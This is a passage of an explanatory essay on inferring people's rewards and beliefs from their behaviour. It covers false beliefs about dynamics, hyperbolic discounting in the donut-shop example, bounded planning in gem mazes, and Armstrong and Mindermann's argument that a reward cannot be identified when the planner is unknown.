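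An animal could misjudge how far the controls carry it or how precisely it can sense its own speed. Kwon and colleagues first train a neural network to perform the task well for every combination of parameters an animal might assume. They then look for the combination that best predicts the observed steering, averaging over the sensations the animal may have had. With 500 simulated trajectories, the estimates closely matched the true parameters.

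In an earlier paper with the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) recovered how far the simulated agent thought the controls would move and turn it, and how erratic it thought its movement was. They describe inferring rewards and dynamics together as ill-posed in general, but solvable if the model is constrained enough. Joint estimation may have worked better here than on Reddy and colleagues' grid because the foraging and firefly models have a known structure and few parameters, while the grid had a separate reward for every square.

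| Study | Subjects | What the observer recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, grid | Simulated players | Where the player thinks each key leads, and then the reward |
| Reddy and colleagues, moving point | Simulated player | A belief that there is no inertia |
| Reddy and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 12 people | A slower game speed than the real one |
| Wu and colleagues | Simulated forager | Assumed rates and colour reliability, and the costs of actions |
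| Daptardar and colleagues | Simulated firefly catchers | Assumed effect of the controls, and assumed noise |
| Kwon and colleagues | Simulated firefly catchers | Parameters of the assumed dynamics and of the reward |

The researchers built the simulated subjects to fit the observer's model, as Chang and colleagues did with their simulated bus manager. Reddy and colleagues had no separate measure of the 12 people's beliefs to compare with the estimate. Wu, Daptardar and Kwon and their colleagues all left the study of real animals to future work.

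Real subjects are easier to study when the experimenter controls the rules. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* describes an experiment in which two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor with their brain activity. The researchers wrote the equation that turned neural signals into movement, so they knew the cursor's true dynamics exactly, whereas nobody knows the exact dynamics of a monkey's arm. *Computational elements of natural vision* argues for tightly controlled laboratory tasks in general. To model where walkers look, for example, an observer would need to know how uncertain the walkers are about the ground and about where their feet will land, and how strongly they want to avoid effort and mistakes.

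### A student who doubles every detour

The student looking for a food truck shows how a wrong rule can distort one of the observer's conclusions and leave another intact. He values the Mexican truck, M, at 80 and gives it an even chance of being at the far spot. By the earlier detour formula, he is indifferent between looking for it and eating at the Korean truck, K, when K is worth v = 80 − 3d. Suppose he now thinks that every detour is twice its real length. He plans for a distance of 2d, so he switches at

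v = 80 − 3(2d) = 80 − 6d

The observer measures the real distances and finds this line. It still starts at 80, so the observer correctly infers how much the student wants Mexican food. But the slope is 6, so the observer solves 2/m − 1 = 6 and gets m = 2/7. The observer therefore infers that the student thinks there is a 29 per cent chance of finding M, when he really thinks the chance is 50 per cent.

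If he multiplies every distance by k, the observer infers a belief of

2 / (1 + k(2/m − 1))

instead of m. With m at 0.5, the formula gives these results.

| Detour as he imagines it | Slope of the line | Belief the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of its real length | 0.75 | 114% |
| Half its real length | 1.5 | 80% |
| Its real length | 3 | 50% |
| Twice its real length | 6 | 29% |
| Three times its real length | 9 | 20% |

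In the first row, the observer can tell that something is wrong, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. In the other rows, a plausible belief fits every choice perfectly.

The error shows up when the observer uses the inferred belief to predict a new choice. Suppose M is in plain view 10 steps away, and K is beside the student and worth 65 to him. The observer expects him to walk to M, which should be worth 80 − 10 = 70 after subtracting 10 for the walk. The student thinks it is worth only 80 − 20 = 60, so he stays at K.

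The student would produce the same line if he found each step twice as tiring, but telling him the true distance would distinguish the two explanations. His line should return to 80 − 3d if he had misjudged the distance, but it would stay the same if he found walking more tiring.

### Making the rule part of the hidden state

If the student has never walked around the building, his mistake looks like ordinary ignorance. He doesn't know how long the detour is, just as he doesn't know which truck is behind the building. The observer can treat both unknowns the same way by adding the length of the detour to the hidden state.

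Let φ stand for the rule, such as the length of the detour or the speed of a game. Each state of the enlarged model is a pair (s, φ), and its dynamics are

T̃((s, φ), a, (s′, φ)) = T_φ(s, a, s′)

The rule stays the same while the rest of the state changes. The person knows what would happen under each possible rule, but not which rule is true. A wrong belief about the dynamics then becomes a wrong starting belief about φ, so it again counts as ignorance of a hidden state.

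Daptardar and colleagues suggest a similar extension in which the parameters change slowly and the agent adapts to them as it learns. The observer then needs more parameters to describe these changes, as they note, and the agent could be wrong about those parameters too.

An observer who adds the rule to the hidden state must also predict how the student will learn. When the student walks the detour and finds that it takes 10 steps instead of 20, he should correct his belief. His line for the next lunch should then be 80 − 3d, provided he hasn't changed his mind about where M parks. But if K is always good enough to keep him at the near spot, he never walks the detour, and his mistake could last for years even if his reasoning is sound.

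### Rules the person never considers

The person can only learn the true rule if their starting belief gives it some probability. Suppose the player with no idea of inertia considers a range of rules, but under all of them the point stops shortly after she releases the key. As she watches the point drift, she will come to favour whichever of these rules predicts its movement best. Practice will make her more confident in that rule, but she can't learn about inertia this way.

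If what she saw was impossible under all of her rules, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the model would make no prediction about what she believes next. A real player would probably be surprised and think of a new rule, but a POMDP has no step for inventing one.

The observer also needs a complete enough list. Wu and colleagues give the example of an animal that superstitiously believes two independent food sources are linked. Their method can detect the superstition only if the observer has included such links in the model. Daptardar and colleagues warn that, with real data, the best-fitting parameters don't show that the animal belongs to the family of agents in the model.

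### People who see the outcome and don't learn

Someone who gives the true rule even a small probability should learn it quickly from clear evidence. Suppose a Lunar Lander player starts 90 per cent sure that the game is slow and gives the real speed a 10 per cent chance, and that what she sees during each landing is three times as likely at the real speed as at the slow one. Her odds on the real speed start at 1 to 9 and triple with every landing. After two landings she should think the two speeds equally likely, and after five she should be 96 per cent sure of the real one.

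A much more stubborn starting belief delays this by only a few landings. If she starts by giving the real speed a one-in-a-million chance, she should still be 98 per cent sure of it after 16 landings. To still believe in the slow game after 45 landings, she would have to start by giving the real speed a chance of less than about one in 3 × 10²¹, which is effectively zero.

Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that a player's beliefs stay the same, which they consider reasonable for people who have practised with a system but still find it hard to control. When they asked the players whether they had improved over time without help, the average answer was 3.08 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. If the players kept believing that the game was slower than it was, ignorance of the speed is a poor explanation, because they saw the craft fall at its real speed on every attempt. But the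 players' own impressions are a rough measure of learning, and they may have corrected the belief without becoming quick enough to act on it.

Saving effort is another reason a person may learn slowly. *Frugal inference for control* models an agent that knows exactly how the world works but loses reward for every bit of information its beliefs contain about the hidden state. When this penalty is large, the agent does better with a vaguer belief than Bayes' rule would give it. An observer who leaves out the penalty might conclude that the agent underestimates how reliable its senses are.

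Increasing the penalty for mistakes could help distinguish between these explanations. An agent that is saving effort should then use the evidence more fully. An agent that wrongly thinks its senses are unreliable should draw the same conclusion from a given observation as before, although it might look more often.

### More rules, more unknowns

Enlarging the hidden state also makes the observer's task harder. With ten possible states and five possible rules, there are 50 combinations, so a free starting belief adds 49 unknowns instead of nine. Even one extra unknown can prevent the observer from recovering the others. The slope of the student's line is k(2/m − 1), so no number of indifference points can separate how he judges distances from how likely he thinks M is.

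*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses the same problem for AI systems. Because behaviour only partly reveals a system's model of the world, the paper calculates limits on what the system might do in a new situation under any model that fits the data, rather than choosing one model.

The same approach works for the student. Suppose the observer knows that the student's line is v = 80 − 6d but not how he judges distances. Since m cannot exceed 1, k can be anything from just above 0 to 6. If M is in plain view 10 steps away, the student could think it is worth anything from 20 to almost 80 after accounting for the trip. He will certainly go if K is worth less than 20 and stay if it is worth 80 or more. Between those values, the observer can't predict his choice without other evidence, such as the student's own estimate of the distance.

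Extra unknowns can also hide errors of reasoning. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes a task with two feeding sites, only one of which can give food at a time. After each attempt, the food may switch to the other site, and even the active site sometimes gives no food. A reward proves that the site was active, so ten rewards are no more informative about this than one. A forager that only adds up its rewards and failures would miss this and put up with more failures after ten rewards than after one.

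If the observer assumes that the forager has fixed beliefs about the rates, this behaviour rules out correct reasoning, because every reward would bring a correct reasoner back to the same belief about which site is active, whatever rates it believed in. But if the forager may be unsure how often the food switches, a run of ten rewards suggests that switches are rare, so it makes sense to blame the next few failures on bad luck and stay longer. To rule out this explanation, the experimenter could give the forager thousands of attempts at the same switching rate before the test. A forager that reasons correctly would know the rate by then, so the number of earlier rewards should no longer affect how soon it leaves.

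## Donut shops and puzzles: temptation and limited planning

People can reason correctly about everything they have seen and still choose badly, because they value things differently once those things are close. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe Alice, who is looking for lunch and takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe. The route passes a donut shop, where she stops and eats. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to another branch of the same shop that was closer to her starting point, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking.

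### Why the donut wins at the door

Evans and colleagues explain the walk by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward that is d steps away by

1 + kd

where k measures how impatient the person is. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

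Here is an invented example of how this could happen to Alice. A donut is worth 10 to her, lunch at the cafe is worth 24, and k is 1. The far branch is 4 steps along her route, and the cafe is 2 steps beyond it. The near branch is 3 steps from her starting point in the opposite direction.

| Where Alice is | Donut at the near branch | Donut at the far branch | Lunch at the cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
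| At the start | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| One step before the far branch | 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| At the door of the far branch | 1.3 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

Alice prefers the cafe until she reaches the door. The discount factor γ in a standard POMDP could not produce this reversal. It multiplies the value of the cafe by γ² relative to the far branch wherever she stands, so her preference at the door is the same as at the start. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* cites a proof that this kind of discounting, called exponential, is the only one that never causes such reversals.

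Alice is what economists call a naive planner. She expects to go on ranking her options as she does now, so she doesn't foresee that she will stop for a donut. Beth, Evans and colleagues' sophisticated planner, discounts in the same way but predicts her own choices correctly. With Alice's numbers, Beth knows that the short route will end in a donut, which is worth only 2.0 to her at the start. If there is an 8-step route to the cafe that avoids the far branch, she takes it, because it is worth 24/9, or about 2.7. If that route took 10 steps, it would be worth less than the 2.5 she could get at the near branch, so she would go there instead.

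Alice has a false belief about what she will do at the door. An observer could try to count this as ignorance of a hidden state, her own future choice. But correcting the belief would only make her like Beth, who knows everything and still walks further than she needs to. Beth's detour comes from a conflict between what she wants now and what she will want at the door, so ignorance can't explain it.

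### Temptation, ignorance or taste

Alice's walk has several possible explanations, unlike the five food-truck walks that no belief or preference could explain. She may have wanted a donut all along but not known that the near branch was open. She may have known about both branches and preferred the far one. Or she may have wanted to go to the cafe and given in to temptation.

Beth's walk is ambiguous too. Her long route passes a noodle shop, and if the shop is closed, she may have gone there for noodles, found it shut and settled for the cafe.

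Evans and colleagues built a model that considers all these explanations together. It infers the person's starting belief, rewards, discount rate k and softmax noise, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. If the model assumes that Alice knows which shops are open and likes both branches equally, it infers that she is either naive or extremely erratic. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, or she wouldn't have set off towards it, but not so much more that she could resist the donut. In the constructed example, with a donut worth 10, the cafe must be worth between 17.5 and 30.

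### Three experiments with human judges

The researchers then asked people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after seeing two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. This shows that people find temptation plausible when the experimenter has ruled out ignorance and suggested temptation as an answer.

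In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier walks, didn't know how much the walker knew, and wrote explanations in their own words. There were 31 people in Alice's group and 40 in Beth's. For both walks, explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences were more common than temptation. One participant wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". The model also ranked temptation below false belief and preference, because temptation explains the walk only if the values fall within a narrow range, whereas someone who doesn't know about the near branch will walk to the far one if they like donuts enough.

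In the third experiment, 50 people saw one character make three trips, two to a donut shop and one to the cafe by the long route. A model without temptation infers that the character prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59 per cent probability, plus or minus 5 points, that the character prefers the cafe, and 54 per cent of participants chose the cafe as the character's preference.

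Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but their 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the interval should be about twice as wide, because 7 points is roughly one standard error for 50 answers. The result still suggests that people don't just count meals, since a count of two donuts to one cafe lunch would have led most of them to answer donuts. But people who were confused by the trips and guessed would also have split about evenly.

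### A false belief in place of a temptation

The second experiment shows that human judges readily explain temptation as ignorance. An observer using the free-prior version of hidden-state ignorance must do so, because the model does not include temptation.

Suppose half of all walkers prefer the cafe and half prefer donuts. Three in ten can't resist a donut at close range, one in ten don't know about the near branch, and anyone else takes Alice's route by accident one time in a thousand. Tempted cafe-lovers then make up 15 per cent of walkers, and donut-lovers who don't know about the near branch make up 5 per cent, so an observer who allows for temptation will conclude that there is a 75 per cent chance that Alice prefers the cafe. If the observer's model leaves out temptation, a cafe-lover could have reached the donut shop only by accident, and the chance that Alice prefers the cafe falls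 to 1 per cent.

Because Alice's starting belief is a free parameter, the model attributes the effect of temptation to ignorance of the near branch and infers the reverse of her true preference. A helpful observer relying on this inference would tell Alice about the near branch so that she can get donuts sooner.

If Alice knows about the near branch on her next walk and still heads towards the cafe and stops at the far branch, ignorance can't be the reason. But the observer can then decide that she prefers the far branch to the near one, which still ranks donuts above the cafe. A better test would be to move the far branch off the route to the cafe. Alice would then reach the cafe, while someone who preferred that branch would go to its new location.

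An observer who knows that someone discounts hyperbolically may still be unable to work out what is best for that person. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit that follows has a reward of 30. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to someone at the entrance, so a naive planner joins. Once the person is inside, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

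The choice inside the gym depends only on the effort of exercise and half its benefit. Someone for whom exercise takes 1 unit of effort and has no benefit would make the same choice, although exercising would leave the first person 14 better off and the second 1 worse off. Watching them at the entrance could help. But the paper proves that, in general, even unlimited observation of someone who discounts non-exponentially doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy. It is also unclear what "best" means when the same person would give different answers at the entrance and inside.

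### Puzzles that end in failure

Someone can also see everything, want the same thing throughout and still fail because they didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a maze where a player tries to reach one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once. A player who wants a gem behind two doors may use her only key on the first door before collecting the others she needs, and permanently lock herself out.

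The model player plans in short stretches:

1. She draws a random thinking budget, the number of positions she will consider before she moves.
2. She searches ahead from where she is, usually from the position that looks most promising, judged by the steps taken so far plus a rough estimate of the distance left. The estimate can ignore locked doors.
3. When she reaches the goal in her head or runs out of budget, she follows the partial plan she has.
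4. When that plan ends, or something unexpected happens, she draws a new budget and plans again.

The observer simulates many such players for each gem and gives more weight to those whose moves match the real player's. The rough estimate of distance matters because the only reward is at the end. Earlier models of short-sighted people gave no weight to anything beyond a fixed horizon, so a player far from every gem would have no reason to choose one direction over another.

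Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of players who want the red gem open the first door because they don't plan far enough ahead to notice the second, and that 2 per cent of players who want the yellow gem open the first door by mistake. If the two goals start out equally likely, a player who opens the door is 15 times as likely to want the red gem as the yellow one. An observer who assumes optimal planning with softmax slips will conclude that the player probably wants the yellow gem, because opening the door delays someone who wants that gem by only a few steps but is a far worse mistake for someone who wants the red one.

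### How the models compare with people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their model's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model that assumed optimal planning with softmax noise.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added accidental moves to the model player and tested the model more thoroughly. Participants earned more money the more probability they gave to the true goal. Over 16 paths in the gem maze, the model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. When a player used up a key and locked herself out of the red gem, people recognised that she wanted it as soon as she opened the first door. The model that assumed optimal planning instead assigned more probability to the yellow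 gem, the only one she could still reach without a key.

Alanqary and colleagues got the best fit from that model with its softmax parameter, β in the notation used here, at 0.125, the lowest value they tried. At that setting, someone choosing between two actions whose values differ by 2 picks the better one only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent when β is 1. The model couldn't represent failures of planning, so it could accommodate a few of them only by treating every player as nearly random.

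On gem paths where the player took only a few false steps, models that allowed only for accidental moves did slightly better than the richer model. In a second task, where the player stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, the optimal-planning model did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues think this is because the player had to undo only one or two moves, which the model could easily treat as noise.

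Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often the observer's top guess was the player's actual goal. After a quarter of the moves in the gem maze, their model was right 74 per cent of the time, while the optimal-planning model was right 44 per cent of the time, even with access to the complete paths in advance. After three-quarters of the moves, the figures were 74 and 80 per cent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the inefficient paths in this test with their own model of the player, which made the comparison easier for their model.

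They then tested their model on 30 paths from each of five real people. After three-quarters of the moves, it identified the right goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze (chance was one in three) and 73 per cent of the time in the word puzzle (chance was one in five). The sample is small, but the test measures how often the model identifies people's actual goals, not just how well it agrees with other observers.

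An observer who can explain mistakes only by ignorance could attribute the wasted key to a false belief. Perhaps the player thinks a key can open several doors, or hasn't noticed the second door. Unlike in the donut case, this explanation gets the goal right, since a player with either belief would still want the red gem. But it leads to the wrong remedy, because explaining the rules won't help a player who already knows them. She will make the same kind of mistake in the next maze that requires a long plan.

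*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that an observer who models short-sightedness correctly can learn more about people's rewards when they are short-sighted, because their behaviour then varies more with those rewards. For example, a good planner who goes straight to a distant prize reveals little about the small prizes she ignores. A short-sighted planner goes to whichever small prize is nearby and worth having, so her path also shows how she ranks the small prizes.

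### Forgetting and biased updating

In Alanqary and colleagues' word puzzle, a player who means to spell "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer", then notices and corrects the word. The model represents this lapse, which resembles forgetting, by giving the goal a fixed chance at each step of turning into a scrambled version of itself, and the same chance of turning back. People recognised "pear" as soon as its four letters were in the stack. The optimal-planning model assigned higher probability to words like "reap", which take fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model, which includes the lapse, made inferences that correlated at 0.86 with the average judgements of 27 people.

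The best-fitting chance of a scramble was 20 per cent per step. Taken literally, that gives the player a 39 per cent chance of aiming at the wrong spelling after three steps. The 20 per cent figure is better read as a sign of how forgiving the observers were than as an estimate of how often people lose track of a word. The model covers only confusion about the goal, so it doesn't represent a player who forgets a fact she has seen, like Harold forgetting the locked door.

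Biased updating is harder to detect because it can look like a different opinion about the evidence. Suppose Harold thinks the library is equally likely to be open or closed, and then passes two lit windows. Each window is nine times as likely to be lit if the library is open. By Bayes' rule, he should be 90 per cent sure that it is open after the first window and 99 per cent sure after the second. If he gives the evidence too little weight, so that each window only triples his odds, he will be 75 per cent sure after the first window and 90 per cent sure after the second.

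An observer who assumes that Harold updates correctly will infer from his confidence after one window that he started out only 25 per cent sure that the library was open. That starting belief predicts that he will be 96 per cent sure after the second window, so the observer could notice the error. But an observer who also allows Harold to be wrong about how informative lit windows are can explain his confidence after both windows, by supposing he thinks a lit window is three times as likely when the library is open as when it is closed. Asking Harold how often the lights are on when the library is closed would help to separate the two explanations.

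In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) considered the tendency to judge recent events as more probable than they are, but concluded that such biases depend too much on context to carry over to their simulated mazes. Their agents instead over- or underestimated the chance that a move would go as planned, which is a wrong belief about the dynamics rather than a fault in updating. When these agents made no random slips, an observer who assumed optimal planning still learned rewards good enough to earn about 88 per cent of the maximum.

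### Any reward fits if the method of planning is open

Each new kind of error the model allows gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the observer assumes nothing about how the person plans.

They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. If π is the behaviour the observer sees, every pair with

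p(R) = π

fits perfectly. For any reward at all, some planner completes the pair. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The table applies this to Alice's walk.

| How Alice plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Well, but she thinks the near branch is closed | Donuts more than the cafe |
| Naively, with hyperbolic discounting | The cafe more than donuts |
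| She takes this walk whatever she wants | Nothing |
| She always takes the next step with the highest reward | Exactly the steps she took |
| She always takes the next step with the lowest reward | To avoid exactly the steps she took |

The explanations in the last three rows can be extended to fit everything Alice ever does, so watching her in new surroundings won't rule them out. The proof that two sets of dynamics identify a reward doesn't help, because it assumes that her method of planning is known. Adding hidden states doesn't help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also covers POMDPs. They add that for anything a helper does for Alice, some reward that fits her behaviour makes that help at least half as bad as the worst possible help.

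Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, does not rule out the strange pairs in the last three rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, these pairs are among the simplest that fit, because a short program can build each of them from the behaviour itself. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward changes the length very little, so a person who is good at getting what she wants looks no simpler than one who is equally good at getting what she hates.

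Finally, they conjecture that the pair we would call reasonable is much more complex than the strange ones. A reasonable pair has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For instance, experimenters have found that an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The planner would have to account for that difference.

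### Replies to the argument

The conjecture can be challenged. The strange pairs are built from a complete description of behaviour, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest version of that description. But the shortest version might work by specifying what the person wants and how she plans, just as a few physical laws and a starting point can summarise a long list of events. The reasonable pair, though complicated, would then be about as simple as any other.

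This reply does not address the reversed pair. A program that picks the best action is about as long as one that picks the worst, and changing the sign of every reward adds almost no length. Simplicity therefore gives an observer no good reason to think that people usually pursue what they like.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as nearly rational, because these can't be inferred from behaviour alone. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. Hidden-state ignorance is an assumption of this kind, because it specifies how the agent plans.

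Even that can leave behavior consistent with opposite rewards. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player holds a full house that only one hand can beat, and she calls when her opponent bets very confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the winning hand. She plans well in both cases, and what she believes about his hidden cards determines which reward fits. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how she reaches her decision, since a calculation based on the cards would suggest that she wants the money. They concede that we would first have to know which parts of the process represented the cards.

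An observer might also infer the correct reward with a planning assumption that is only roughly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the observer infers a wrong reward.

### Learning how people plan from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour with as few assumptions as possible. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to a love of short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

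They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two other assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks, as in Reddy and colleagues' work on wrong beliefs about the rules and in the later *Supervised Reward Inference*. In the other, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person plans nearly optimally, so a neural network first learns to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts to the person's behaviour.

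The researchers tested both on 12 kinds of simulated agent in small mazes. Some were optimal, some discounted hyperbolically, some were short-sighted and some misjudged risks, and half also made random softmax errors. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn by following what the observer had learned.

| What the observer did | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal planning | 67.0% |
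| Assumed softmax planning | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from scratch, with no rewards known | 2.6% |

The last row is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The observer in that row was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls of the maze, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the observer that started from an optimal planner. It had found a planner and a reward that together reproduced the behaviour, but the reward was almost useless on its own.

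Learning the planner introduced some error, because a neural network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal planning. On the six kinds of agent that made no random slips, it obtained between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent of the maximum reward, while the network that started from an optimal planner obtained between 82.6 and 88.5 per cent. The exact calculation assumed the wrong planner for five of those six and still did better on all of them. The researchers suggest that assuming optimality can work in these mazes because, if an agent eventually reaches the best square, the observer can see which one it is, and going there and staying is nearly the best plan. The advantage disappeared when agents made random slips. For an agent whose only fault was softmax noise, the exact calculation obtained 8.7 per cent and the network 91.3 per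 cent.

These results come from 8,000 examples of behaviour by simulated agents whose biases stayed the same in every maze. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. A student who misjudges how long a paper will take may accurately judge how long it takes to walk to lunch, so a planner learned from one task could mislead an observer about the other.
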